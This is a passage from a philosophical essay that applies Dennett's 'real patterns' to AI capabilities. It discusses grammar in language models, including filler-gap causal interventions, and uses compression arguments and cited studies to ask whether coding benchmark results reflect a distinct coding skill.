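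The reply protects Fodor's theory of belief, but it also limits what the theory can explain about capabilities. Coding ability is more like the habit of bringing out the queen than like a belief about where the queen is. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that language agents, programs built around a language model, have beliefs in Fodor's sense, and that "their language of thought is English". Such an agent might store the sentence "the fault is in the date parser" and act on it, but storing "I am good at repairing faults" would not make it better at repairing them. Anyone looking for an inner counterpart to a capability will therefore have to look for a mechanism rather than a stored sentence.

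### From Fodor to Churchland

Dennett places five views of belief on a scale. None of the five philosophers was writing about AI capabilities, so the last column of the table adapts their views to that subject.

| Philosopher | View of beliefs | Translation: coding ability in AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Jerry Fodor | They are real only if matching structures exist in the brain. | A model has it only if some internal component corresponds to it. |
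| Donald Davidson | They are real, and different descriptions of them are like different temperature scales. | A model can have it, and evaluators who describe it differently are measuring the same thing in different units. |
| Daniel Dennett | They are real patterns in behaviour, and rival patterns can be equally real. | A model has it if attributing it predicts behaviour well, though a conflicting description may do equally well. |
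| Richard Rorty | The pattern is only in the eyes of the beholders. | It is a way of talking that evaluators share, and its popularity tells us nothing about the models. |
| Paul Churchland | There are none, and neuroscience will replace talk of them. | No model has it, and a better account of what models compute will replace the term. |

Davidson and Dennett both think that talk of beliefs is an indirect way of measuring how a person is disposed to behave. They disagree about the comparison with temperature, because 32 degrees Fahrenheit and 0 degrees Celsius never lead to different predictions, whereas Dennett thinks two accounts of a person's beliefs can. In his example, the gamblers Brown and Jones now predict what a woman called Ella will do. Suppose they each make 1,000 predictions. In 880 cases they agree and are right, and in 60 they agree and are wrong. In the other 60 they disagree,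 and each is right 30 times. Both have been right 910 times, and if there is no pattern to who is right when they disagree, neither can improve by copying the other.

One of those 60 cases might be whether Ella will kill herself. If Brown correctly predicts that she will, Jones can still attribute his own wrong prediction to noise, just as Brown does after wrongly predicting that she would order steak. Dennett concludes that there need be no deeper fact that settles which of them described her real beliefs, though he thinks an interpretation loses credibility once its defenders need far-fetched excuses to save it. The lack of a deeper fact would be uncomfortable for anyone who cares about one case much more than the rest. For example, two descriptions of an AI model could predict its behavior equally well overall and still differ on whether it would delete a user's files.

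Rorty's view has trouble explaining why some predictors do better than others. A sailor off the coast of Maine is better off with a current nautical chart than with a road map of Kansas because the chart shows where the rocks are. Dennett thinks that talk of beliefs succeeds for the same sort of reason. If its success came only from people encouraging one another, it would be no better than astrology. Astrology's followers also see patterns everywhere, but nobody has got rich by betting on those patterns, even though astrologers have made money by selling them.

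Churchland agrees that talk of beliefs predicts behavior well, but expects neuroscience to find something so much better that people will give it up. Dennett grants that this could happen. A description of every neuron would certainly predict more than talk of beliefs does, but hardly anyone could use it, just as hardly anyone could use a list of every cell in the Life machine. The same objection applies to Churchland's view when it is extended to AI capabilities. A full record of a model's arithmetic already predicts its output very accurately, but it doesn't help someone decide which jobs to give the model. To replace "coding ability", researchers would need a description that was both more accurate and reasonably short.

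The scale fits AI less well, because everyone on it except Rorty starts from the premise that people predict one another very reliably by attributing beliefs, and the argument is about why. With AI capabilities, it is often doubtful that the attributions predict reliably, as the maintainers' verdicts on AI patches showed. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) finds a similar difficulty with beliefs. It follows Dennett in holding that a system has a belief to the extent that attributing the belief predicts what the system does, so an explicit inner representation is not necessary. But a change of context easily alters what a language model seems to believe, and a model readily treats a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. On Dennett's view this counts against attributing the belief at all, because a belief that changes with the wording of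 the prompt predicts very little.

### Whether patterns cause anything

Capability realism requires that a capability help cause a model's scores, but a pattern can seem too insubstantial to cause anything. In the Life machine, the rule already determines what every cell will do, which may seem to leave nothing for a chess strategy to cause. Dennett replies in a footnote that finding a predictive pattern of the right sort is finding a causal power. He means a difference in the world that makes a later difference, which people can test by changing one thing and seeing what happens to another.

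His example is a sign reading "Free Lunch" in a restaurant window. It will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, where fewer passers-by will come to believe that lunch is free. Changing the colour or the lettering will matter less than changing what the sign means. Meaning and belief are therefore the right terms for explaining the crowd, even though light, eyes and nerves are involved at every step.

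Dennett's claim is too strong if it covers every predictive pattern. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down will not cause one. The restaurant sign is a better case because staff can change the wording and count the customers. Successful prediction is a reason to suspect a cause, but confirming it still takes an experiment.

The example also involves a capability, reading English. To test whether this ability helps explain the difference between the cities, someone could teach English to people in Tokyo and put the sign up again, without first finding the part of the brain that reads English. Similarly, researchers could train a model further in programming and see whether it then repairs more faults in projects unlike any in the training material. The result would be harder to interpret than in the language class, because the training might also have taught the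 model to follow test instructions more closely. But it would still be causal evidence of a kind that comparing finished models can't supply, and researchers could collect it before anyone had isolated an internal component.

### Is the middle position stable?

Dennett had compared beliefs to centres of gravity for years before *Real Patterns*, and critics objected to the comparison for opposite reasons. Peter Smith argued that centres of gravity are only useful simplifications, whereas Dennett wanted beliefs to be real patterns. Fred Dretske argued that centres of gravity are real. Dennett joked that the two criticisms cancelled out, but admitted that philosophers might see his position as dodging the question.

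Norton Nelkin defended the instrumentalist side in 1994. According to *Patterns, Pragmatism, and Mild Realism* (Cojocariu, 2025), a draft essay for a metaphysics class, Nelkin held that patterns are conveniences that reflect how we organise the world rather than how it is. McAllister traces the idea back to Norwood Hanson, who argued in 1958 that physical theories supply the patterns that make observations intelligible.

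Cojocariu tries to answer Nelkin with data from SBERT, a program that turns each sentence into a list of numbers so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. Sentences that used a word such as "cat" literally had an average similarity of about 0.83, where 1 is the maximum, while figurative uses averaged about 0.46. Cojocariu argues that the method can't have produced a structure like this, since it turned up in several models. But a classifier had already sorted the sentences into literal and figurative, so Nelkin could say that a person had done some of the organising in advance.

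A better reply to Nelkin is that we choose how to organise the data but not which ways of organising it will win bets. An instrumentalist can accept this and still decline to call the winning patterns real. The question is then whether "real" should require more than winning bets, and Wallace (2024), in *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond*, argues that physics cannot use a much more demanding meaning. Physicists describe a sealed box of water both as about 10<sup>24</sup> molecules and as a continuous fluid. If the fluid is only a convenient fiction because it depends on molecules, then molecules are fictions too. They depend on electrons and nuclei, which depend on quantum fields, and even the best theory of those fields is an approximation to something unknown. Dismissing whatever rests on a deeper level would therefore mean dismissing everything that science has described.

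Wallace's standard, which he calls "Dennett's Criterion", is that a pattern is real if theories that include it explain and predict well. This is a strong argument against rejecting capabilities merely because they are described at a higher level than a model's arithmetic. But it supports capabilities less than it supports fluids because, as Wallace notes, physicists also expect a new entity to belong to a theory that someone has derived or constructed from the level below. They have largely done this for fluids by deriving the equations from the motions of molecules. Only suggestive fragments of such a theory exist for thinking, and coding ability is in much the same position.

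Pascal Engel, writing from the realist side, finds the same gap. In *Le patternalisme de Dennett*, Engel (1995) objects that Dennett never discusses exactly how beliefs relate to the physical levels beneath them. He also argues that the notion of a pattern is too weak and indeterminate to support realism about the mind. He considers Davidson's version closer to realism, but still not close enough.

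Dennett ends by asking whether his view is a kind of realism or instrumentalism, and declines to answer because "the view itself is clearer than either of the labels". That is reasonable if only the name is at stake, but there is also the question of whether two systems that behave alike can differ in what they really have. For example, one chess machine might work out its moves while another looks up the same moves in an enormous table. If the data are just the moves, both machines show the same patterns. Dennett's test could distinguish the machines if the data also included what happens inside them, but he does not say when the data should include that.

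Tyler Millhouse finds it unclear how far Dennett's account is committed to realism, according to the PhilPeople summary of *Really Real Patterns* (2022). The paper proposes a criterion that counts a complicated interpretation against a pattern. An interpretation here is a rule that maps states of the system to states of the pattern. If the system really has the pattern, a short program should be able to compute the rule. Millhouse's earlier paper, *A Simplicity Criterion for Physical Computation*, used the length of the shortest such program to rank rival accounts of what a physical system computes. It also required an interpretation to cover what the system would have done if people had intervened in it.

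The Life machine does well by this standard. A short program can translate each arrangement of gliders into a symbol, and the same program works for every position in every game. To "find" a famous game in a patch of meaningless flickering, someone would need a table of that game's moves, much like the 900-bit key that turned static into bars. The table also wouldn't show how the patch would have responded to a different move. The second chess machine uses a table of moves too, but its table does produce good chess. Still, a short program could not find any weighing of one move against another in that machine.

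Millhouse's criterion is stronger than Dennett's, but it doesn't require Fodor's clean copy, since a short program may draw on states scattered across a system. A capability could therefore count as real in a model that has no separate component for it. The criterion shares a weakness with Dennett's test, because no general method can compute the length of the shortest program. When researchers train a second network to read a skill from a model's internal states, and only a very large network succeeds, they have to ask how much of the skill was already in the model and how much the second network learned in training.

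## Grammar in language models

Linguists and philosophers have already debated whether AI systems have one particular competence as a real pattern. The competence is grammar, and the debate took place in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, a journal that prints long articles together with commentaries and a reply. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, argued that linguistic theory describes something real in the behaviour of language models, even if no circuit inside a model implements it. Twenty-five commentaries followed, two of them mainly about real patterns. Futrell and Mahowald answered them in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*

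### Subjects, verbs and bits

Their main example is subject-verb agreement. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb is plural because "keys" is plural, even though the singular "cabinet" is closer. Nobody programs this rule into a language model, which learns only by predicting the next word in a text.

Researchers test for the rule by keeping the start of a sentence fixed and comparing the probabilities of "is" and "are". They can't just check whether grammatical sentences are more probable, because probability also depends on how common the words are. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, gives the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" about 64 times the probability of "The ancient crustaceans expired". When "is" and "are" were compared after plural subjects, GPT-2 gave the correct verb the higher probability every time. With singular subjects, it did so in 79% of cases. People produce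 the right verb in about 85% of such sentences.

These figures allow a rough version of Dennett's test. Suppose a sender wants to tell a receiver which verb ranked higher in each of 1,000 sentences, half of them with plural subjects. The receiver already has the sentences. "Are" ranks higher in about 605 of them. If the sender ignores the subjects, the message takes about 970 bits. If both people use the rule that the verb agrees with the subject, it takes about 370 bits to identify the 105 sentences with singular subjects where the rule fails. The concept of a grammatical subject is therefore worth having if the rule takes fewer than 600 bits to state.

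Futrell and Mahowald expect the processes behind this behaviour to be messy and to match the categories of grammar only roughly, but they do not think this counts against the categories. Dennett imagined aliens who could predict everything people do from the physics of their atoms but had no concept of belief or desire. The aliens would foresee that a clump of atoms would move towards a coffee shop, without knowing that somebody wanted coffee. A theory that explained agreement by listing neural activity, without mentioning grammatical subjects, would have the same defect. Grammar can be real without being stored anywhere, just as someone can believe that the moon is not made of cheese without having that belief stored.

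The argument could also explain why language models work at all. A program predicts text better if it finds a compact way to represent the preceding text, and grammar is part of what makes text compressible. Futrell and Mahowald borrow an illustration from Stephen Wolfram. The fraction 3227/555 is 5.8144144144..., with 144 repeating forever. Anyone who notices the repetition can work out, without doing the long division, that the millionth decimal digit is 4.

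Futrell and Mahowald want linguists to go beyond finding a compressible pattern. They imagine discovering a single unit in a model that has a positive value exactly when one word stands in a certain structural relation to another. That would be strong evidence that the relation is useful for processing language, though they stress that no real experiment would give such a clean result. A failed search would be harder to interpret, because the researchers might have used the wrong method, models might manage without a relation that people need, or people might not need it either.

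### Question words and the gaps they fill

A harder test uses sentences like "I know who the man liked". "Liked" normally needs an object after it, as in "I know that the man liked him". In the first sentence nothing follows "liked", but English speakers understand "who" as the person the man liked. Linguists call "who" the filler and the empty place after "liked" the gap. The two can be far apart, as in "I know who the boy said that the man liked", so a program that uses only the last few words will miss the connection.

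Many constructions have fillers and gaps, and most linguistic theories treat them as sharing an underlying structure. *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald, 2025) tested whether these constructions also share structure inside language models. (Mahowald also co-wrote the journal article.) The study used seven constructions and paired each sentence with a similar one that had no gap.

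| Construction | With a gap | Without a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Question after "know" | I know who the man liked (gap). | I know that the man liked him. |
| Question after "wonder" | I wonder who the man liked (gap). | I wonder if the man liked him. |
| Direct question | Who did the man like (gap)? | Did the man like him? |
| Relative clause | The boy who the man liked (gap) was... | The boy and the man liked him. |
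| Cleft | It was the boy that the man liked (gap). | It was clear that the man liked the boy. |
| Pseudo-cleft | Who the man liked (gap) was... | That the man liked it... |
| Topicalization | Actually, the boy the man liked (gap). | Actually, the man liked the boy. |

At each word of a sentence, a language model computes a long list of numbers, which it revises layer by layer. The researchers looked for a direction in the space of these lists that carries the information that a gap is coming. Let b be the list at some word in a sentence without a gap, s the list at the same place in the paired sentence with a gap, and a the direction, written as a list of length one. The intervention replaces b with

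b + (s · a − b · a) a,

where s · a measures how far s extends along a. If b is (3, 1), s is (5, 7) and a is (0, 1), the result is (3, 7). The second number now comes from the sentence with a gap, and the first is unchanged. In a real model the direction can run across many numbers at once, so it need not correspond to any single unit.

The model then continues from the altered list. Suppose it has processed "I know that the man liked", which needs an object such as "him". If the swap makes a full stop more likely instead, the model is behaving as though the sentence contained a filler. Boguraev and colleagues adjusted the direction until such swaps worked as well as possible on a set of training sentences, without changing the model itself. They used three models from the openly published Pythia family, which are small by current standards, with between 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters (the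 numbers a model learns in training).

The important test was to find a direction using six constructions and apply it to the seventh, because success on the training constructions would prove little about shared structure. The researchers also applied the direction to two kinds of sentence it should not affect. One tested subject–verb agreement, which can also connect distant words but involves no gap. The other contrasted verbs that need no object, as in "Last night some man ran", with verbs that do. The choice was again between a full stop and "him", so a direction that only made full stops more likely would have affected these sentences too.

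Boguraev and colleagues found that the swaps carried over to constructions they had left out. The effect was significantly larger than in either control at every position tested in one-clause sentences, and at nearly every position in two-clause sentences. Results were similar across all three models. Earlier studies, most of which had examined only model outputs, had reached conflicting results about whether models process these constructions in a shared way.

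A single direction can thus partly replace seven separate ones, and it applies to cases that were not used to find it. The experiment also provides causal evidence, which is still lacking for coding ability. The researchers changed a model's internal state in a way that linguistic theory had suggested, and the output changed as expected.

### Shared structure without a module

Transfer was weaker when the sentences used to find the direction were about people and the test sentences were about things, or the reverse, even within one construction. On the usual theories, changing "who" to "what" does not change the sentence's structure, so it should not have affected a module that dealt only in structure. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude that the models contain a grammar module, a separate part that handles every gap by the same rule.

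Directions from questions after "know" and "wonder" transferred well to rarer constructions, but transfer from other constructions to those questions was weaker. Directions from the other constructions transferred well to pseudo-clefts, which are rare and resemble questions. Boguraev and colleagues suggest that common constructions appear often enough for a model to develop robust ways of processing them, and that it handles rare constructions using what it has learned from similar common ones. Directions from relative clauses, the most common construction, transferred poorly, which the researchers attribute to relative clauses being unlike the rarer constructions. The explanation is plausible, but seven constructions are too few to establish it.

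Longer sentences raised a further difficulty. A direction found in one-clause sentences worked on the opening words of two-clause sentences, where a model cannot yet know that a second clause is coming. Its effect fell sharply at the first verb and recovered gradually, becoming clear again only at the second verb. A purely modular account would have predicted success in both clauses. Overall, the paper concluded that transfer between main and embedded clauses was not strong.

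Arguably, the models have captured the human rule imperfectly. The researchers point out that the human rule may be imprecise too, since nearly all theories of syntax allow exceptions and people make mistakes. Their experiment can't settle this, and it used only English sentences built from templates.

It also tested only direct-object gaps, while much of linguists' interest is in where gaps are forbidden. English allows "How many cars did they ask if the mechanics fixed?" but not "How many mechanics did they ask if fixed the cars?" In the commentary *Machine yearning*, Murphy and colleagues cite work on English and Norwegian in which language models learned different restrictions from the ones people follow. They conclude that models imitate language without capturing its principles. This is too strong if it means that the models have no structure of their own, because the interventions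 found some. But it is a fair warning that a description of a model based on human grammar may fit ordinary sentences very well and still need a long list of exceptions for rarer ones.

### In the language or in the head?

In their commentary, *The language of real patterns*, Ryan Nefdt and James Ladyman ask where the patterns of grammar are found. (Ladyman helped formulate the stricter definition of a real pattern.) They note that linguists who follow Noam Chomsky look for grammar in the mind, whereas computational linguists have mostly studied the sentences people produce. A pattern in those sentences may not be the same as the one in speakers' minds.

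A model trained on English will produce text with English patterns in it, and these patterns might reflect the training text more than the model. One way to separate the two is to train a model on text that fits two rules equally well, then test it where the rules require different words. Futrell and Mahowald describe a study by Ahuja and colleagues in which every verb in the training text stood directly next to its subject. A model could learn from this text either that verbs agree with their subjects or that they agree with the nearest noun. The researchers then tested the models on phrases like "The key to the cabinets". The models favoured "is", which agrees with the subject, over "are", which agrees with the nearest noun.

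The test sentences differed in kind from the training data (they were out-of-distribution). Nothing in the training data favoured one rule over the other, so the preference must have come from how the models learn. According to the reply, earlier networks, trained to turn statements into questions, had learned a rule based on word order, while models with a different training objective learned the structural rule from the same data. In these cases, at least, the pattern depends on the learner as well as the language.

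Nefdt and Ladyman also suspect that the comparison with Dennett's example gets the levels backwards. In the Game of Life, a simple rule for cells produces complicated patterns such as gliders, but Futrell and Mahowald put the tidy rules of grammar at the top and the untidy network underneath. If the analogy held, the formal rules might be the basic level, like the rule for cells, and the statistics of everyday speech would emerge from them. Nefdt and Ladyman qualify this by noting that formal linguistics, unlike physics, does not always yield predictions.

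Futrell and Mahowald reply with their comparison to beliefs, which also rest on something complicated. The reply is sound, because Dennett's test does not require the level below to obey simple laws. But it does not rule out another possibility that Nefdt and Ladyman mention, that formal grammar and statistical models track different patterns for different purposes. Climate scientists often use several incompatible models in this way. Evaluators could face the same situation if one description of a skill predicted a model's typical answers and another predicted its rare failures.

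In a separate article, *Are AI language models scientific models of language?*, Ladyman and Nefdt explain how a description can be informative without revealing a mechanism. They use "modal structure" for facts about what would or could happen, as opposed to what has happened. It includes causes, laws and reliable statistical regularities. A description captures some modal structure if it is projectible, and some descriptions capture more than others.

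The examples come from astronomy. Models with the earth at the centre predicted the positions of the planets to several significant figures, using combinations of circles that nobody has to regard as real motions. Kepler's model put the sun at the centre, and it implies that Venus must show a full set of phases like the moon's, because Venus orbits inside the earth's path. Kepler's model therefore has a richer modal structure, but its laws describe only motions, not forces. Newton added the force of gravity but did not explain how it crosses space.

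Ladyman and Nefdt use this scale to argue that language models are good scientific models of some aspects of human language. The same scale can apply to descriptions of the language models themselves. "GPT-2 usually gets agreement right" predicts more results of the same kind. "GPT-2 follows the subject rather than the nearest noun" also predicts what will happen when the two disagree. A claim about a direction that researchers can alter also specifies how to change the outcome. All three could be true of one model, but showing the first does not establish the others. Ladyman and Nefdt acknowledge that successful prediction does not guarantee that a model represents modal structure accurately, although realists take lasting success as a sign that it does.

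### Patterns and algorithms

Raphaël Millière agrees that grammar is a real pattern but thinks that calling it one understates what researchers can discover. In the commentary *Keeping it real*, Millière points out that a great many stable regularities count as real patterns. A grammar is traditionally a more specific hypothesis about the steps a speaker takes to build and transform a structure. Two systems could produce the same sentences by different steps, and Millière expects interpretability research to show which steps a language model uses.

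One hypothesis about subject–verb agreement is that the model stores whether the subject is singular or plural and picks the verb accordingly. In outline, researchers would test this by running the model on "The key to the cabinets" and finding the part of its internal state that seems to hold the subject's number. They would then replace that part with the corresponding part from "The keys to the cabinets". If the hypothesis is right, the model's preferred verb should change from "is" to "are", while replacing whatever holds the number of "cabinets" should make no difference. A model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would show the opposite results, even if the two models chose the same verbs in most ordinary sentences.

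This approach looks for something inside the model, but it requires less than Fodor did, because the steps need not be written out in an inner language and each step can be spread over many units. Allowing steps to be spread out raises the same problem as the 900-bit key that turned static into bars. A complicated enough translation of a network's states can make any network seem to carry out any algorithm.

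Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, discuss a small case that shows how a translation between two circuits can supply part of the structure it is used to find. The first circuit has four inputs, each 0 or 1. It checks whether the first two inputs match, then whether the last two match, and finally whether those two answers agree. The second circuit gives the same final output, but none of its parts records whether the last two inputs match. One part records the first comparison, and another holds the final answer. An observer can still recover the missing comparison, because the last two inputs match exactly when those two parts hold the same value. With that translation, the second circuit counts as a version of the first. It even responds correctly to interventions, as long as the observer sometimes changes both parts at once.

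Here the observer adds only one comparison. The observer contributes more when the translation is larger, and Geiger and colleagues warn that allowing translations too freely may lead researchers to accept too many claims about what a system represents. As safeguards, Millière proposes that researchers allow only reasonably simple translations and require a proposed algorithm to also predict what the model does under new interventions and on out-of-distribution inputs.

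Futrell and Mahowald share the enthusiasm but doubt that the answers will be so clear-cut. They warn that an overly expressive interpretability method can find structure that isn't there. They also reject the demand for a circuit that carries out a grammatical function exactly and without loss, since a human brain wouldn't meet it either. Grammatical categories may themselves come in degrees. In one study they cite, a language model represented the subjects of passive verbs as less subject-like than those of active verbs with an object. Researchers could label each word as either a subject or not, but they would lose information.

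The experiment on gaps partly meets both of Millière's conditions. It allowed only a single direction at each position and layer, which leaves little room for the method to produce structure that isn't in the model, and it tested that direction on constructions that had not been used to find it. It showed that a model carries some information, shared across constructions, that a gap is coming, but it did not identify an algorithm by which the model computes that information or uses it when it reaches the verb. Millière may be right that such an algorithm exists and that researchers will find it. Until they do, the claim that the model handles gaps in a partly shared way is better supported than any particular account of how it does so.

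### From grammar to other skills

Evaluators can borrow several methods from this work. They can compare pairs of tasks that differ in only one respect, so that a model's success does not depend on how familiar the rest of the task is. They can also train a small model on data that fits either of two rules and see which rule it extends to new cases. To test whether one skill underlies several kinds of task, they can look for a change to the model's internals that affects all of those tasks but not similar-looking tasks.

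All these methods are easier to use for grammar because linguists had a detailed theory of it before language models existed. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* says that linguists found many of the most important real patterns in language, and that its authors' own experiments would have been impossible without linguistics. Boguraev and colleagues knew from theory that clefts and questions belong together despite looking different, and that agreement should work in another way. They also used theory to decide which sentences to pair and which word to expect after a successful swap. Even the unexpected results depended on theory, since the effect of changing "who" to "what" is surprising only if there was reason to expect no effect.

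Prior theory also limits what researchers can find. If they search only for categories linguists have already named, they will not discover ones linguists have missed, and a model may rely on regularities that no human grammar describes. But they do know what they are looking for and can tell when they have not found it.

Most skills that benchmarks measure have no comparable theory behind them. Someone testing coding ability can collect hundreds of fixed bugs, but no established theory specifies which bugs require the same underlying skill to fix, or which tasks only look alike. There is no obvious equivalent of the sentence without a gap. An evaluator could propose a theory, for example that finding a bug and fixing it are separate skills, and work out which tasks should improve together if it were true. Without such a prediction, a change to a model's internals that affected half the problems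 in a coding benchmark would be hard to interpret, because nobody would have said beforehand which problems it should affect.

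## Coding skill

Evaluators have no established theory of which programming tasks need the same skill, so they have to look for the pattern in test results. The simplest form of the data is a table with a row for each model, a column for each coding task, and a pass or a fail in each cell. If coding skill is a real pattern, a description that mentions it should be shorter than a list of all the cells.

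Making such a table involves several decisions, including what counts as a pass. *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools* (Berndt, Ralph and colleagues, 2026) examines the coding benchmarks that companies used for their newest models in October 2026. In one of them, Vibe Code Bench, models build web applications, and a sequence of actions in the application passes if at least 90% of its steps work. Another decision is what each row represents. On most of these tests a model works through a scaffold, a program that gives it instructions and tools, so each result belongs to the model and scaffold together. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) therefore estimates what each contributes.

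A fail is also ambiguous. The model may have tried to repair the fault and got it wrong, or it may have refused, misread the instructions or used its tools incorrectly.

### What a model would do if it tried

Harding and Sharadin deal with this ambiguity in their analysis of capability. Roughly, a model can do X if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". Their main example is a man called Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. Kevin could have the ability and still make mistakes in a badly lit room. He could also lack it and get every vase right, because he has seen these vases before and remembers which are genuine. His success rate would be misleading in both cases.

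In this sense, a model tries to do X when aiming at X is the best explanation of its output, and it need not want anything. Harding and Sharadin suggest testing this by changing the input. If a model answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?" because it is adding, it should answer 58 when 23 becomes 24, and it should still answer 57 when the question asks for "the sum of 23 and 34". A model instructed to answer 57 to everything gets the original question right, but it still answers 57 when the numbers change. This is close to Dennett's intentional stance, since we can say that a model is trying if saying so helps us predict what it will do when circumstances change.

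The full analysis requires only that there be some set of conditions, such as a prompt and a method of choosing words, in which the model reliably succeeds when it tries. Evaluators may therefore use a different prompt for each model and should discard outputs that were not attempts. On this view, training a model to refuse requests for hate speech usually makes it try less often but leaves its ability to write hate speech intact. Harding and Sharadin admit that a perfect version of such training would be a problem for their analysis. If nothing could get the model to try, most people would say it had lost the ability, although it might still be true that it would succeed if it tried.

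Their test needs some adjustment for code. Renaming a variable should not affect whether a model can fix a bug, but the new patch will contain the new name, and the model may also write a different patch that works equally well. Evaluators would have to compare what the patches do rather than their text.

Base models show why the distinction matters. A base model has learned to predict text but has not had the further training that teaches it to follow instructions and use tools. In *Before They Can Solve*, Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026) ran six base models on SWE-bench Verified, and five solved none of the tasks. The finished versions of those five pass between 38.8% and 80.6%. The researchers then gave base models the record of another model's successful attempt, up to the step just before the one that made the tests pass. With 32 tries from that point, the best base models solved 83.7%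 of the tasks. The record gave them a lot of help, because the earlier steps often included finding the fault and writing part of the repair, but the result suggests that many of the zero scores came from trouble with the tools rather than the code.

The analysis leaves open how broad a skill is, because it works for whatever someone puts in place of X. Suppose a model succeeds at 90% of Python tasks and 20% of tasks in Verilog, a language for designing circuits. It can program in Python, but whether it can "program" depends on the mix of tasks, since it would score 83% on a test with nine Python tasks for every Verilog task and 55% on a test with equal numbers. Harding and Sharadin think the tasks should match the model's intended use. That is sensible advice for a company that works only in Python, but it doesn't tell us whether coding is one skill or several, a question that description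 length can help answer.

### An invented table of 4,000 results

In this invented example, 40 models each attempt 100 coding tasks, and 2,400 of the 4,000 results are passes. Listing every result takes 4,000 bits. A sender who uses just the overall pass rate of 60% can reduce this only slightly, to about 3,884 bits.

Suppose the sender ranks the models from best to worst. Forty models can stand in 40! different orders, so specifying one takes log<sub>2</sub>(40!), or 159 bits. The sender then gives each task a place in the ranking and predicts that every model above that place will pass and every model below it will fail. Each task has 41 possible places, including one above the best model and one below the worst, so each needs about 5.36 bits and the hundred tasks need 536. If these predictions are wrong in 10% of cells, listing the 400 exceptions takes about 1,876 bits with the same code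 used for the wrong dots in Dennett's frames.

| Part of the description | Bits |
|---|---|
| Order of the 40 models | 159 |
| Places of the 100 tasks | 536 |
| 400 exceptions | 1,876 |
| Total with a ranking | 2,571 |
| Total with only the pass rate | 3,884 |

The ranking makes the description about a third shorter, but part of this saving comes from some tasks being harder than others. Suppose that half of the tasks are easy, with 36 of the 40 models passing each, and half are hard, with 12 passing each. A sender who states how many models pass each task, and then which ones, needs about 2,979 bits. The description with a ranking is 408 bits shorter, and only those 408 bits of the saving depend on some models being consistently better than others.

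A ranking also helps predict results on tasks outside the table. If the twentieth model passes a new task, the fifth will probably pass it too. Ge and colleagues made predictions of this kind using results from four coding benchmarks. They gave each model, scaffold and task a single number, and these numbers predicted results on a benchmark they had left out better than each model's average success rate did.

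None of this shows what put the models in that order. If it was memorised answers, the ranking may not hold for new tasks.

### Does coding need its own ranking?

Even if the ranking holds up, it may have little to do with coding. Suppose the sender and receiver already share a ranking of the same 40 models based on tests of mathematics, science and other subjects. They can reuse it for the coding table without sending any extra bits, whereas a separate coding ranking takes 159 bits to send.

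If the general ranking gets 12% of the coding results wrong and a separate coding ranking gets 10% wrong, adding the coding ranking shortens the list of exceptions by about 241 bits. That is more bits than it takes to state the coding ranking, so coding is a pattern of its own. If the general ranking gets only 11% wrong, the saving is about 124 bits, which is too little to justify a separate ranking. The break-even point is when the general ranking gets about 11.3% wrong, which is only about 52 more mistakes in 4,000 results than the coding ranking makes.

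A shorter description could keep the general ranking and move a few models. Naming a model and its new place takes less than 11 bits, so moving five takes about 53. In the 11% case, if moving five models were enough to bring the exceptions down to 10%, the change would save 124 bits, well over the 53 needed to describe the moves. Coding would then be the general pattern with a few corrections.

Something like this seems to be true of Anthropic's models. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) compares each model's place on a general index with its place on an index made only from software engineering benchmarks. In most generations, Claude models did better at software engineering and worse at mathematics than their general scores would suggest. The method also resembles a correction to a shared ranking. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific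 ECI*, the software index keeps the benchmark difficulties from the general index and re-estimates only the models' abilities. However, a model can be included with results on only two software benchmarks, so individual results can be noisy.

For most models, the general ranking predicts how they rank on coding well. Researchers usually measure agreement between tests by rank correlation, which is 1 when two tests put the models in the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated, and −1 when they are reversed. Epoch AI compared 15 benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same subject and 0.68 between benchmarks in different subjects. So a model's rank on a mathematics or reasoning test predicts its rank on a coding test nearly as well as its rank on another coding test would. Both figures may be too high for someone choosing between current models. As Epoch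 AI points out, models released years apart rank in the same order on almost any test, and some pairs of benchmarks had only five models in common.

Other analyses also find one dominant pattern. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single factor accounts for 75% of the variation in the scores of 156 models on ten standard benchmarks. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which uses a different set of benchmarks, the figure is about half. That essay also finds a much weaker second pattern, barely distinguishable from noise, on which the Claude models score highest. Doing well on long tasks, such as operating a computer or playing the game Factorio, raises a model's score on this pattern the most, while doing well on mathematics and vision lowers it. No coding benchmark is among those that affect it most. If the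 second pattern is real, it may separate skill at working through a long task from skill at answering a question, and coding would involve both.

The essay also gives two possible explanations for why one pattern dominates. Models might have a single underlying ability, so that a developer who improved it would improve everything. Or they might have many unrelated abilities that rise together because customers want all of them and developers pay to improve them all. The scores would look much the same either way. This is a problem for the realist argument that agreement between tests points to a common cause inside the model, because developers' spending could be the common cause instead.

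### Training for one kind of task

One way to separate these explanations is to train a model on a single kind of task and see what else improves. Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, tested seven models that other developers had trained further on records of successful repairs, to raise their scores on SWE-bench. The new tests used code from Django, a web framework that supplies 46% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. Models had to write a missing method (a named block of code that does one job), complete the second half of a method, or find and repair a broken one. They also took LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained programming problems. The results for three of the models, in per cent, were:

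| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Write a method | Complete a method | Repair a method | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 7.0 | 64.1 | 60.2 | 47.4 | 28.2 |
| The same model, trained further as SWE-agent-LM-32B | 40.2 | 66.6 | 55.2 | 40.1 | 25.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 23.0 | 67.4 | 43.5 | 46.8 | 61.0 |

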